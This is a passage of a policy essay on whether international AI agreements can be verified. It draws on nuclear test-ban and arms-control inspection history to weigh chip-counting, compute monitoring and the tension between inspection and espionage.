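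Baker's evidence was that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures. Weaker ones did fail, as IAEA safeguards did in Iraq. The good record also covers few serious attempts to cheat. Baker acknowledges that nobody is widely thought to have tried the worst violation of the American–Russian treaties, keeping far more weapons than the limits allowed, so those systems were untested against it. Inspection has failed in a different way since 2023, as Iran shut inspectors out and New START expired. Both events show that an inspection system lasts only as long as the host accepts it, though neither shows that the inspection methods missed something.

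Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from more pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, that methods improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies use the same chips. They judge that rules on data centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, where the two sides can run checks without revealing private data. They think detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

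Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole project. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obey it, and they want the United States to deny its rivals chips and chipmaking tools instead. By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains their argument about counting and capping. That argument has force against rules on what a model may be used for, but it is weaker against limits on hardware, as their preferred policy shows. Export controls work only if somebody can find out where the chips went, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves complain that current enforcement is leaky. In their example of the Versailles Treaty, the signatories knew that Germany was rearming and did little, which was a failure to respond rather than to detect.

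Fujimoto and Benz object more narrowly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while there is no equivalent for predicting whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a good reason not to base a treaty on how military AI will behave, but it does not apply to counting chips.

Daley's challenge to Baker is harder to answer, because Daley accepts that monitoring can work but argues that improving it may make agreement more difficult. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did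 not ban underground tests.

Neither three nor seven inspections would have given much assurance alone. If there had been 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3% chance of reaching it, and seven a 7% chance. Intelligence could have improved those odds, but Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate.

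For AI, he expects a cycle. A host fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits what inspectors may see. The limits leave doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and these increase the host's fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis can find cheating but can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A daily list of valid attestations, for example, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how many of its chips are broken.

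The history of nuclear test monitoring suggests that better instruments can weaken this cycle. An international network of about 300 stations, most of them built since the 1990s, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests from outside the country. Such technology eased the old dispute over inspections but did not resolve the political disagreements, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 has not entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

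AI has no equivalent of the seismograph. Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably learn from outside what computations another state is running, so checks must happen inside the host's buildings, where disputes over spying are worst. Baker's first condition is therefore also the best answer to Daley, who calls for equipment that lets the host confirm that nothing beyond the agreed result has left. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but that protection against a hostile government remains conjecture. He wants both sides to test candidate equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring over two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.
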